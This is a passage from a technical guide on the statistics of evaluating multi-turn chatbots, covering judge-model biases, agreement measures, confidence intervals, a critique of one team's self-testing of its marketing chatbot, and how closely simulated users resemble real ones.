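Hiding the models' names does little to prevent the bias. In a related test with single answers to medical questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. A tester can instead use a judge from a model family that isn't under test, or several judges from different families.

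Judges also favour longer replies. In the eight-message conversations, doubling the length of a doctor's replies was associated with a rank 2.7 places better. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer reply can be more thorough. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, separates length from quality more cleanly by comparing answers that human annotators rated equally good. When the judge preferred one of these answers, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

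The effect of presentation order is easier to control. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on every criterion. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the two texts swapped places. A tester should run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

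### Agreement with people: ImpactBench

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each conversation contained a particular behaviour, such as encouraging the user to reflect on her own reasoning or using pet names for her.

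Luna was also one of the ten models tested. It came second overall on helpful behaviours and on avoiding harmful ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, came first on both. The ranking may be accurate, but scores from a judge from another family would make it more convincing.

To check the consistency of their judge, Luna, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it judge 240 conversations three times each. Luna gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them. They also asked outside experts to review a sample, and Luna agreed with the expert majority in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

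Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first column below shows one possible set of counts that matches ImpactBench's two figures. The second shows an invented case in which failures are rare.

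| | Half of the conversations fail | Few conversations fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and judge both pass it | 15 | 30 |
| Only the experts pass it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the judge passes it | 3 | 3 |
| Experts and judge both fail it | 15 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 84.7% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | −0.09 |

In the first case, the experts and the judge each pass half of the conversations, so chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. In the second, each passes 33 of the 36, so chance agreement is $(33/36)^2 + (3/36)^2 \approx 0.847$. The second judge missed all three real failures and raised three false alarms, yet its percentage agreement is the same as the first judge's. Since memory failures may be rare in a good assistant, a tester should publish the four counts along with kappa.

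The expert check also covered few conversations. Only 36 had ratings from several experts, and these covered four of the benchmark's 809 behaviours. If the 83.3% comes from these conversations, it means 30 out of 36. The experts also often disagreed with each other. Two experts chose the same category (pass, borderline or fail) between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the behaviour.

Judges can agree well with humans on average but poorly on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.66 between three judges and a human consensus, with values for single criteria ranging from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge's agreement with humans on the diet probes is therefore weak evidence about its agreement on the budget probes.

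If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the overall failure rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard formula,

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1},$$

where sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the failures and passes 98% of the good conversations. If it flags 12% of all conversations, the true rate is about $0.10/0.58 = 17\%$. The correction can't rescue a judge that flags nothing. It can also mislead in a comparison if the judge is more lenient with one assistant than with another, so each assistant needs its own error rates.

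### How many independent results are there?

One hundred conversations of eight turns each produce 800 turn scores, but those scores are not independent. An assistant that gets the user's budget wrong at turn 2 will probably get it wrong again at turn 3. The tester should therefore reduce each conversation to one score, such as the share of probes the assistant passed, and treat the conversation as the unit of analysis.

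Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent either, because a hard scenario tends to be hard every time. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between scenarios. At $\rho = 0$, another run of an old scenario is as informative as a new scenario. At $\rho = 1$, every run of a scenario has the same result, so repeats add nothing. With $N$ scenarios and $R$ runs of each, the equivalent number of independent runs is

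$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NR}{1 + (R-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 scenarios, five runs of each and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between runs of the same scenario, the 500 runs are equivalent to $500/3 \approx 167$ independent runs. If the assistant succeeds in 80% of the runs, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3.5 points for 500 independent runs. Repeating the same $N = 100$ scenarios more times could never raise the equivalent number above $N/\rho = 200$, while running 500 different scenarios once each would provide 500.

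Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation between runs of the same problem on 99 programming problems, with five runs each. The median was 0.74, and intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been. The correlation could well be lower for conversations, because the simulated user also varies from run to run. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a rough estimate, so a small pilot can roughly estimate the correlation for conversations.

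These calculations apply to conclusions about new scenarios of the same kind. If a tester cares only about the 100 scenarios in the test, differences in their difficulty are no longer a source of error. Repeated runs are then very useful, and the interval becomes narrower.

### Intervals for one assistant

The usual margin of error for a proportion, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly in small samples. For the two faults out of nine that the coffee chatbot's check caught, it gives a range from −5% to 49%. The *Wilson interval* stays between 0 and 1:

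$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

The 95% Wilson interval for two out of nine is 6% to 55%. If ImpactBench's agreement figure means 30 out of 36, its interval is 68% to 92%.

The Wilson interval assumes independent results, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, so it suits a test with one run per scenario. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which the usual formula relies on.) Even the 68% to 92% interval is probably too narrow, because the 36 conversations came from only four behaviours.

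With repeated runs, a *cluster bootstrap* is a better choice. For 100 scenarios with five runs each, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all five runs of every scenario drawn and calculate the average score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

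*evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates the procedure. Drawing single runs instead of whole scenarios would again make the estimates look more precise than they are. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Each group should contain all the results that depend on one another. If 20 of the 100 scenarios are variations on the Istanbul trip, the tester should draw or leave out all 20 together. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues similarly drew whole behaviours, each with all its scenarios and the results for all ten models.

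### Comparing two assistants

Two assistants should face the same scenarios, so that the tester can subtract their scores scenario by scenario. A hard scenario lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes much of this shared effect. If both averages have the same standard error $s$, and the assistants' scenario scores have a correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

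With $s = 3.1$ points and $r = 0.7$, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.7 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 8.6 points. A six-point lead would therefore exceed the margin of error only in the paired analysis. For repeated runs, the tester can apply the same cluster bootstrap to the differences.

Pairing also changes how much repeated runs help. In comparisons between two models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that rerunning the models typically caused more noise than the choice of questions. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' high correlation if much of the difficulty is common to both models and cancels out in the comparison. In that case, more runs can make the comparison more precise even when they barely improve the estimate for either assistant.

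ImpactBench compared its top two models with a paired analysis. Terra beat Luna by 2.1 points on avoiding harmful behaviours, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.8. Its lead on helpful behaviours was 0.2 points, with an interval of −1.3 to 1.7, so either model could be better on that measure. Neither interval accounts for the variation from running the simulated user or the judge again.

Ten assistants make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two "significant" differences on average. *evalci* includes Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows, and applies it to every pair, not just the interesting ones.

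### Success in every run

Pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed, falls quickly as $k$ grows. An assistant with a 90% chance of succeeding in each independent run has a pass^8 of $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$.

That calculation assumes that every scenario has the same 90% chance. Suppose instead that the assistant always succeeds in 80 of 100 scenarios and has a 50% chance in the other 20. Its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is

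$$0.8 \times 1^8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 80\%.$$

Raising the overall average to the power of $k$ can underestimate pass^k but never overestimate it. A tester should use the formula from τ-bench instead. That formula requires at least $k$ runs per scenario, so it can't estimate pass^8 from five runs.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

- the number of scenarios, runs per scenario and turns per conversation, including conversations that ended early
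- the exact versions of the assistant, the simulated user and the judge, with their prompts and settings
- how each probe was scored, and how much of the history the judge saw
- the number of passes and attempts for each probe type, not just an overall average
- the four counts and kappa from a human check of the judge, how many people rated each conversation, and how often they agreed with each other
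- how many of the judge's outputs contained no usable verdict, and how the tester counted them, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this as part of a judge's reliability
- a 95% interval, the method behind it and the unit it resamples
- for comparisons, the paired difference with its interval, the number of comparisons, and whether the verdicts held when the order was swapped
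- for pass^k, both $k$ and the number of runs per scenario

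## A small evaluation worked through

Few published evaluations report everything on that list, but some report enough for readers to recheck their results. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes how a team tests its own marketing chatbot before each release. (To dogfood a product is to use it yourself.) The chatbot has eight specialised agents that run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

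The team tests the chatbot in three ways. They ask it single questions from a bank of up to 138 and score each answer. They simulate users with a goal, such as finding the better of two options and applying it to a project. They also run a *random walk*, in which a model improvises follow-up questions to test whether the chatbot keeps the context.

The goal-directed test has 108 scenarios, with five types of goal and five styles of user, from sceptical to friendly. In the latest run, users reached their goal in 77% of scenarios, and 70% of scenarios passed overall. Loss of context accounted for 24 of the 224 recorded failures. The team then promotes the version if it meets every threshold, holds it for review if it misses some but at least 60% of scenarios pass, and otherwise rolls it back. These three options first appeared in Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026).

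One of the 21 runs led to a promotion. It was the last of nine runs that day, whose pass rates ranged from 57% to 70%, and the threshold was 70%. The interval for the promoted run's pass rate is 60% to 77%, so it may have passed by luck. A borderline version will eventually pass a fixed threshold if a team runs it often enough.

In practice, only the single-question test can block a release automatically. The random walk has no release thresholds, and the people who decide on a release use its results only as guidance.

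### How the random walk works

1. The program sends the chatbot a seed question, such as "What is my current status?"
2. It continues with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise ends the conversation.
3. If it continues, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses one of six kinds of follow-up (clarification, deeper dive, comparison, action, challenge or pivot) and writes the question. The chatbot answers.
4. The program lowers the probability by 0.15 and returns to step 2, up to a limit of four follow-ups.

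The probabilities of continuing are therefore 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.25, and the expected number of turns is

$$1 + 0.7 + 0.7 \cdot 0.55 + 0.7 \cdot 0.55 \cdot 0.4 + 0.7 \cdot 0.55 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.25 \approx 2.3.$$

Under this procedure, 30% of conversations should end after the seed question. But Maiorano reports 15 conversations of two to four turns each, with 41 turns in total. The chance that all 15 would get at least one follow-up is $0.7^{15}$, or about 0.5%, so the team's program probably differs from the published algorithm. Leaving out one-question conversations would give an average of about 2.8 turns, close to the observed 2.7. This would be sensible because a single question can't test memory, but anyone who copies the published version will be unable to use about 30% of their conversations for that purpose.

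The total of 41 turns also means that between five and nine of the conversations had only two turns. Returning to an earlier topic takes at least three turns, so at least a third of the conversations were too short to include a return.

### Ten perfect scores and four zeros

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each conversation from 0 to 5 on context retention, topic continuity, reference consistency, follow-up quality and memory accuracy, and gives an overall score. A conversation passes if it scores at least 3 overall and at least 2 on context retention.

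The 15 conversations had an average overall score of 3.6. Ten scored 5 and four scored 0, so the remaining one must have scored 4. Nine scores of 4 and six of 3 would give the same average, but then no conversation would have failed on its overall score, whereas four of the real ones did. Maiorano also points out that the average doesn't describe typical behaviour.

The number of failures is more informative, but 15 conversations give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. For four failures out of 15 (27%), the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 52%.

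Maiorano instead gives a bootstrap interval for the average score, from 2.33 to 4.67. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all simulations with fewer than 100 results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found the same problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. So Maiorano's interval probably understates the uncertainty.

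Maiorano describes all four conversations with an overall score of 0 as a complete collapse of context, but their memory scores make this doubtful. Memory accuracy averaged 4.13 over the 15 conversations, or 62 points in total. The other 11 conversations could have received at most five points each, or 55, so these four must have received at least seven between them. The judge may have given points for memory when there was little to remember, or some of these conversations may have failed for another reason. The transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check.

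Maiorano also compares the score of 4.13 for memory accuracy with the 3.73 for context retention, and suggests that the chatbot handles explicit references better than implied context. The difference is only six points summed across the conversations, and two conversations could have produced it.

### Do single answers predict conversations?

The overall scores from the random walk had a rank correlation of −0.15 with scores for single answers and 0.05 with scores from the goal-directed test. Maiorano concludes that the tests detect different problems and that the team needs all of them.

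With 15 conversations, a correlation of −0.15 has an interval from about −0.6 to 0.4. Maiorano calls two measures complementary if their correlation is between −0.4 and 0.4, but this interval extends well below −0.4. Maiorano marks these figures as having low statistical power and calls the analysis preliminary.

The correlation is also hard to interpret. The run had 116 single questions and 15 conversations, and Maiorano doesn't explain how they were matched. Pairing each conversation with its own seed question would make sense, but if the pairs were unrelated, the correlation would be near zero even if one test predicted the other well. Even with good pairs, the correlation would probably be low because the chatbot passed 97% of the single questions on average, which leaves little variation.

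The conclusion is still plausible. Li and colleagues found that a model's rank on whole tasks did not predict how much its performance dropped in conversation, although they compared only five models.

### Counting kinds of question instead of subjects

Maiorano measures topic drift as the number of different kinds of question divided by the number of turns. In the published example, a seed question and four follow-ups of different kinds give a drift of 4/5, or 0.8. Counted this way, the score depends on the length of the conversation, since a two-turn conversation always scores 0.5 and a four-turn conversation can score at most 0.75. No conversation could score 1, but the reported scores go up to 1, so the program must count differently from the example.

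The larger problem is that most of the six kinds of follow-up don't change the subject. Suppose the traveller asks about a flight, then asks for clarification, more detail and a comparison with another flight. Her drift is 0.75, although she has talked only about flights. If she had pivoted three times instead, to visas, restaurants and the weather, her drift would be 0.25. The team also didn't record which kind each follow-up was, so nobody can count the pivots behind the average topic continuity score of 3.87.

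The model that writes the follow-ups receives only the last two turns. This had little effect on the 15 conversations, because at most five of the 26 follow-ups came late enough for the seed question to be missing from those turns. But longer conversations would not test memory better, because the simulated user would no longer have its own first question and could return to it only by accident. No one decides beforehand which details the user should mention either, so there is no answer key for memory accuracy.

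### One model family and no human check

Gemini models write the follow-ups, the chatbot's answers and the scores. Maiorano acknowledges the risk of using one model family for all three, and notes that the judge is a larger model than the one that writes the chatbot's routine answers. But the chatbot's complex answers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model as the judge.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer themselves. The effect varied widely between models, and the tests did not include Gemini, so the size of the effect in this evaluation is unknown.

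The choice of simulator and judge models can also shift all the scores. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, replaced the simulated user and the judge together. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.8% of the conversational tasks in all three runs when Claude Opus 4.6 filled both roles, but only 34.2% when GPT 5.4 did. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in every version, and the models didn't consistently benefit from a judge of their own family. Maiorano's average of 3.6 might therefore have been quite different with another simulator and judge, even with the same chatbot.

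*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulator, judge and tested model to come from different families. Its own experiment breaks this rule because it uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and judge and includes Gemini models among the 17 it tests. The rule is much easier to follow when a team tests only one chatbot.

Nobody compared the conversation scores with human judgments, though the team had two people rate 60 single answers as pass or fail. The raters agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, and the judge agreed with one rater on 80% and with the other on 73%. But rating single answers doesn't test whether the judge can detect a fault that depends on several turns. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a coffee-ordering chatbot, the automatic check was better at catching faults within one reply, such as an invented statistic, than at catching a lost reference to an earlier order.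 Maiorano allows 15 minutes for a person to assess a conversation, so assessing all 15 conversations would have taken less than four hours.

### A redesign with planted details

The same team could test context retention with conversations like this invented one, in which the user gives two conditions early on and the last question depends on both.

| Turn | With a change of subject | Without a change of subject |
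|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I only manage the Recife shop, so leave the others out. Which headline did better in October, A or B?" | The same |
| 2 | "From now on, count mobile visitors only." | The same |
| 3–5 | Three questions about adding a colleague to the account | Three general questions about writing headlines |
| 6 | "What click rate did headline A get in September?" | The same |

The last question is about September so that the chatbot can't copy a figure from its answer about October. It also leaves out phrases like "back to the headlines", which would signal the return to the earlier topic. In a third version, the user asks the full question in a new chat: "What click rate did headline A get in September among mobile visitors to the Recife shop?"

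All three versions have the same right answer. Comparing the new chat with the conversation about headlines shows how much the conversation lowers accuracy. Comparing the two conversations shows the additional effect of leaving the subject and returning to it. The tester should also count how often the chatbot's own replies repeat either condition.

No judge is needed for the last answer. The team's single-question test already has a program that extracts numbers from replies and checks them against the database. If the tester picks data where each combination of conditions gives a different result, a wrong number also shows what went wrong:

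| Click rate in the reply | Conditions the chatbot applied |
|---|---|
| 4.1% | Recife and mobile visitors (correct) |
| 3.4% | Recife, but all visitors |
| 5.2% | Mobile visitors, but all shops |
| 3.9% | Neither |

The test needs many different conversations rather than a single template with the names changed. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, identified recurring patterns in real conversations and generated new dialogues from them under controlled conditions. These dialogues include casually mentioned constraints, later changes and irrelevant topics. The team could generate test conversations from its own chat logs in the same way.

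### How many scenarios?

The required number depends on the smallest effect the team wants to detect. Let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy between two versions, and $d$ the share of scenarios in which one version succeeds and the other fails. The formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) is then equivalent to

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2},$$

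where $\alpha$ is the significance threshold and $1-\beta$ the chance of detecting the effect.

Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of the questions correctly in a new chat and 75% in conversation. This 15-point loss is near the lower end of the range Li and colleagues found. If success in one version were unrelated to success in the other, $d$ would be $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. This assumption is cautious because a hard scenario is usually hard in both versions, which makes $d$ smaller.

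With two planned comparisons, the threshold for each should be 2.5% instead of 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the team needs

$$N = \frac{9.5 \times (0.30 - 0.0225)}{0.0225} \approx 118$$

scenarios, or 120 in round numbers. If the chatbot then succeeds in 90 of 120 conversations, the Wilson interval is 67% to 82%. The 11 successes in Maiorano's 15 conversations give an interval of 48% to 89%.

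The new test would still miss small changes between releases. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 560 scenarios, even if only 18% of them changed from success to failure or the reverse.

### The number of calls

In each scenario, the chatbot receives 13 messages, one in the new chat and six in each of the two conversations. After each of the first five replies in a conversation, a simulator from another model family answers the chatbot's question if there is one and otherwise sends the next planned message. A judge from a third family reads each finished conversation once to look for other faults, such as advice about headlines in an answer about the account.

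| | 15 random walks | 120 scenarios in three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the chatbot | 41 | 1,560 |
| Calls to the simulator | 26 to 52 | 1,200 |
| Calls to the judge | 15 | 240 |
| Total | 82 to 108 | 3,000 |

The random walk needs 52 simulator calls if choosing the kind of follow-up and writing it are separate calls, and questions from the chatbot would add some more. Maiorano puts the cost of the simulator and judge in the goal-directed test at $0.17 for about 520 calls, so the 1,440 calls here would cost around 50 cents at the same rate. This excludes the chatbot's replies, which would probably cost much more because one message can involve several of its agents.

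The judge's verdicts also need a human check. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people, and recommends correcting them using a random sample with human labels. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average score in the sample from the human average, then adds the result to the judge's average for all conversations. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 240 conversations. In a sample of 40, it passes 32 (80%) and people pass 28 (70%). The difference is −10 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 70%.

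One person could read the 40 conversations in ten hours at 15 minutes each, which would cost $200 at Maiorano's rate of $20 an hour. This is far more than the simulator and judge would cost, but the team doesn't have to repeat the reading for every release. The team does need a new sample when it replaces the judge or when a release changes the chatbot's replies enough to affect the judge's errors.

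The random walk would still be useful alongside the new test, because improvised questions can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Evaluators would then use it to find problems to investigate, for which 15 conversations can be enough, rather than to estimate how often the chatbot fails.

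## Comparing the behaviour of simulated and real users

In the redesigned test, the simulator mostly sends planned messages about the Recife shop. Real customers may write half as much, repeat both conditions in every question or give up after turn 3. A tester can check for these differences by comparing simulated conversations with logs of real ones.

Reading transcripts one at a time isn't enough. It's believable that a user thanks the chatbot for a good answer. If simulated users do so in 90 of 100 conversations and real users in 10, the simulator is a poor substitute for them, but no single transcript would reveal it. The comparison therefore covers whole sets of conversations:

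1. Collect real conversations and summarise what each user wanted.
2. Give each summary to the simulator and let it talk to an assistant.
3. Label both sets in the same way, for example by the kind of feedback in each user message.
4. Compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.

### Total variation distance

If $P(c)$ is the share of real messages with label $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the *total variation distance* is

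$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|.$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no label in common. Here is an invented example with three categories of feedback:

| Feedback | Real users (%) | Simulated users (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Positive | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Negative | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The differences add up to 70 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, 35%. At least that share of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones. Of every 100 simulated messages, 25 would have to change from positive to no feedback and 10 from positive to negative feedback.

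Two sets of real conversations would differ somewhat by chance, so the tester should also calculate the distance between them. A simulator cannot be expected to produce conversations closer to real ones than that.

The measure also doesn't account for what the user is reacting to. A simulator that praises wrong answers and complains about right ones could have a distance of 0. Google Research's *ConvApparel* checks for this by pairing a simulator trained only on conversations with a good shopping assistant with a bad one. The simulator should become frustrated, as people did.

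### realsim

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real users with a framework called realsim. It uses about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs. In each conversation, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The conversations cover 16 domains, including cybersecurity, nutrition, poetry and travel planning.

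A language model summarised each user's task in fewer than 20 words, and seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. One simulator was UserLM, which was trained on real user messages to write similar ones. The other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each with two prompts. The first told the model to be "a human user", and the second gave it a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. Both prompts also said that people make typos, type as little as they can and spread information over several turns.

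Liu and colleagues compared the conversations on eight dimensions: what users asked for, their feedback, emotions, personal disclosures and knowledge, and the length, language and errors of their messages. The table gives some of the results, with total variation distances in percent.

| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Errors | Distance: feedback | Distance: personal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
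| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with persona | 6.3 | 524 | 3.0 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 with persona | 5.2 | 412 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

Adding a persona, a phrase of fewer than ten words, more than tripled the amount GPT-5.2 wrote, to an average of 300 words per message, compared with 21 for real users. UserLM's figure is low partly because Liu and colleagues followed its makers' advice and rejected any UserLM message of more than 25 words, so it could never imitate someone who pastes in a long email.

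The simulated users also revealed more about themselves than real users did, often mentioning relationships, past events and plans. Personas widened this gap for all three models. However, the task summaries left out personal details, so the simulators had to invent them. A simulator with a closed list of facts, like the Istanbul traveller's, might behave differently.

Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones. There is weaker evidence that they complain too little. When the researchers checked the automatic labels on 90 conversations, the labels for positive feedback were fairly accurate, but the model had found only 15 cases of explicit criticism, too few to check those labels well.

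Simulated users are generally too polished, but UserLM and GPT-5.2 without a persona made about as many errors as real users. If the figures are counts per conversation, though, GPT-5.2 made its errors over more than four times as many words.

No simulator was realistic in every respect. GPT-5.2 with a persona came closest to real users in the emotions it expressed, despite writing 14 times as much as they did. UserLM was the closest overall, but in conversations about job applications it left out the past clients and coworkers that real users mentioned. A tester should therefore use logs from the chatbot's own domain where possible.

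Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to and could make chatbots look better than they are. This is plausible, but they compared only the users' behaviour, whereas Dou and colleagues also compared the resulting scores.

### Behaviours that nobody thought to label

A fixed set of labels can only reveal differences that the researchers expected. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its categories from the conversations. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded to answers and so on. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups.

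To check the groups, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

With $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ now standing for the shares of real and simulated conversations in group $c$, and $M$ for the average of the two distributions, the main measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

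It is 0 if the distributions are identical. The first sum grows when the simulator doesn't do things that real users do, and the second grows when it does things that real users don't.

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For a baseline, they matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. These are the results for six of the simulators:

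| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were much further from real users than real users were from each other. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell from the descriptions whether a user was real at least 90.9% of the time. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at rejecting solutions and asking for alternatives, but it failed to reproduce the terse, businesslike users and added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks.

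Some of the gap between simulated and real users may come from the assistant. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, while the real users talked to the chatbots in the logs, and a better answer gives a user less reason to complain or rephrase. The baseline doesn't correct for this difference, because both of its conversations come from the logs. The same problem affects realsim.

Many simulators also behaved alike. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. If an assistant gets similar scores from two simulated users, both may just be unrealistic in the same way. Drawing each conversation at random from one of two simulators helped a little when the two were different enough. For example, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226.

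### RealUserSim

One way to make simulators more realistic is to give them descriptions of real people. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to read the WildChat messages of 7,311 users and write instructions for imitating them. The resulting 7,275 profiles contain up to 15 instructions each, and every instruction has examples from the user's messages. One instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", as in "hmm i think the older people".

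In a test on 600 conversations, a judge decided whether a simulated user matched the real one on each of five dimensions. Giving the simulator a profile raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Without a profile, the simulator was poor at matching everything except the user's technical knowledge, which it matched 93% of the time with or without one. On the other four dimensions, which concern style and behaviour, profiles raised the average match rate from about 7% to 33%.

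These results may be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed examples that came from the conversation under test, but they kept the instructions. If a user had only one conversation in the logs, the instructions were based on the same conversation that the simulator had to imitate. The results may also be inflated because GPT-4o served as the user, the assistant and the judge.

The same work examined handwritten style instructions, like those for Mei Davis in τ-bench. Models often exaggerate such instructions, a tendency Zhu and colleagues call Directive Amplification. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's instructions and 514 without them.

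Removing the instructions raised the assistant's average success rate on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, with gains for all six simulators, but made almost no difference on the airline tasks. A tester who describes the Istanbul traveller as "impatient" could therefore get a different test from each simulator, whereas a limit of 5 to 20 words per message leaves less room for interpretation.

Adding real profiles to the versions without style instructions lowered average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that real communication styles are harder to handle. But the averages are weak evidence, because the changes ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3, depending on the simulator and the type of task, and there were only 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks.

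In one of their failed conversations, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations without affecting the other passengers. The simulator, given a terse profile, wrote only "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. Someone scoring the transcript for memory could conclude that the assistant had forgotten a condition that it never received.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also gives the simulator instructions about a user's behaviour, but it can generate new users as well as imitate those in the logs.

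### UserLM

The other approach is to train a model on real user messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* does this with UserLM and reports that models that are better assistants are worse at simulating users. Later results are mixed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models were not more faithful, as Zhu and colleagues note. But among the prompted models in Mehri and colleagues' test, two of the most capable, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closest to real users.

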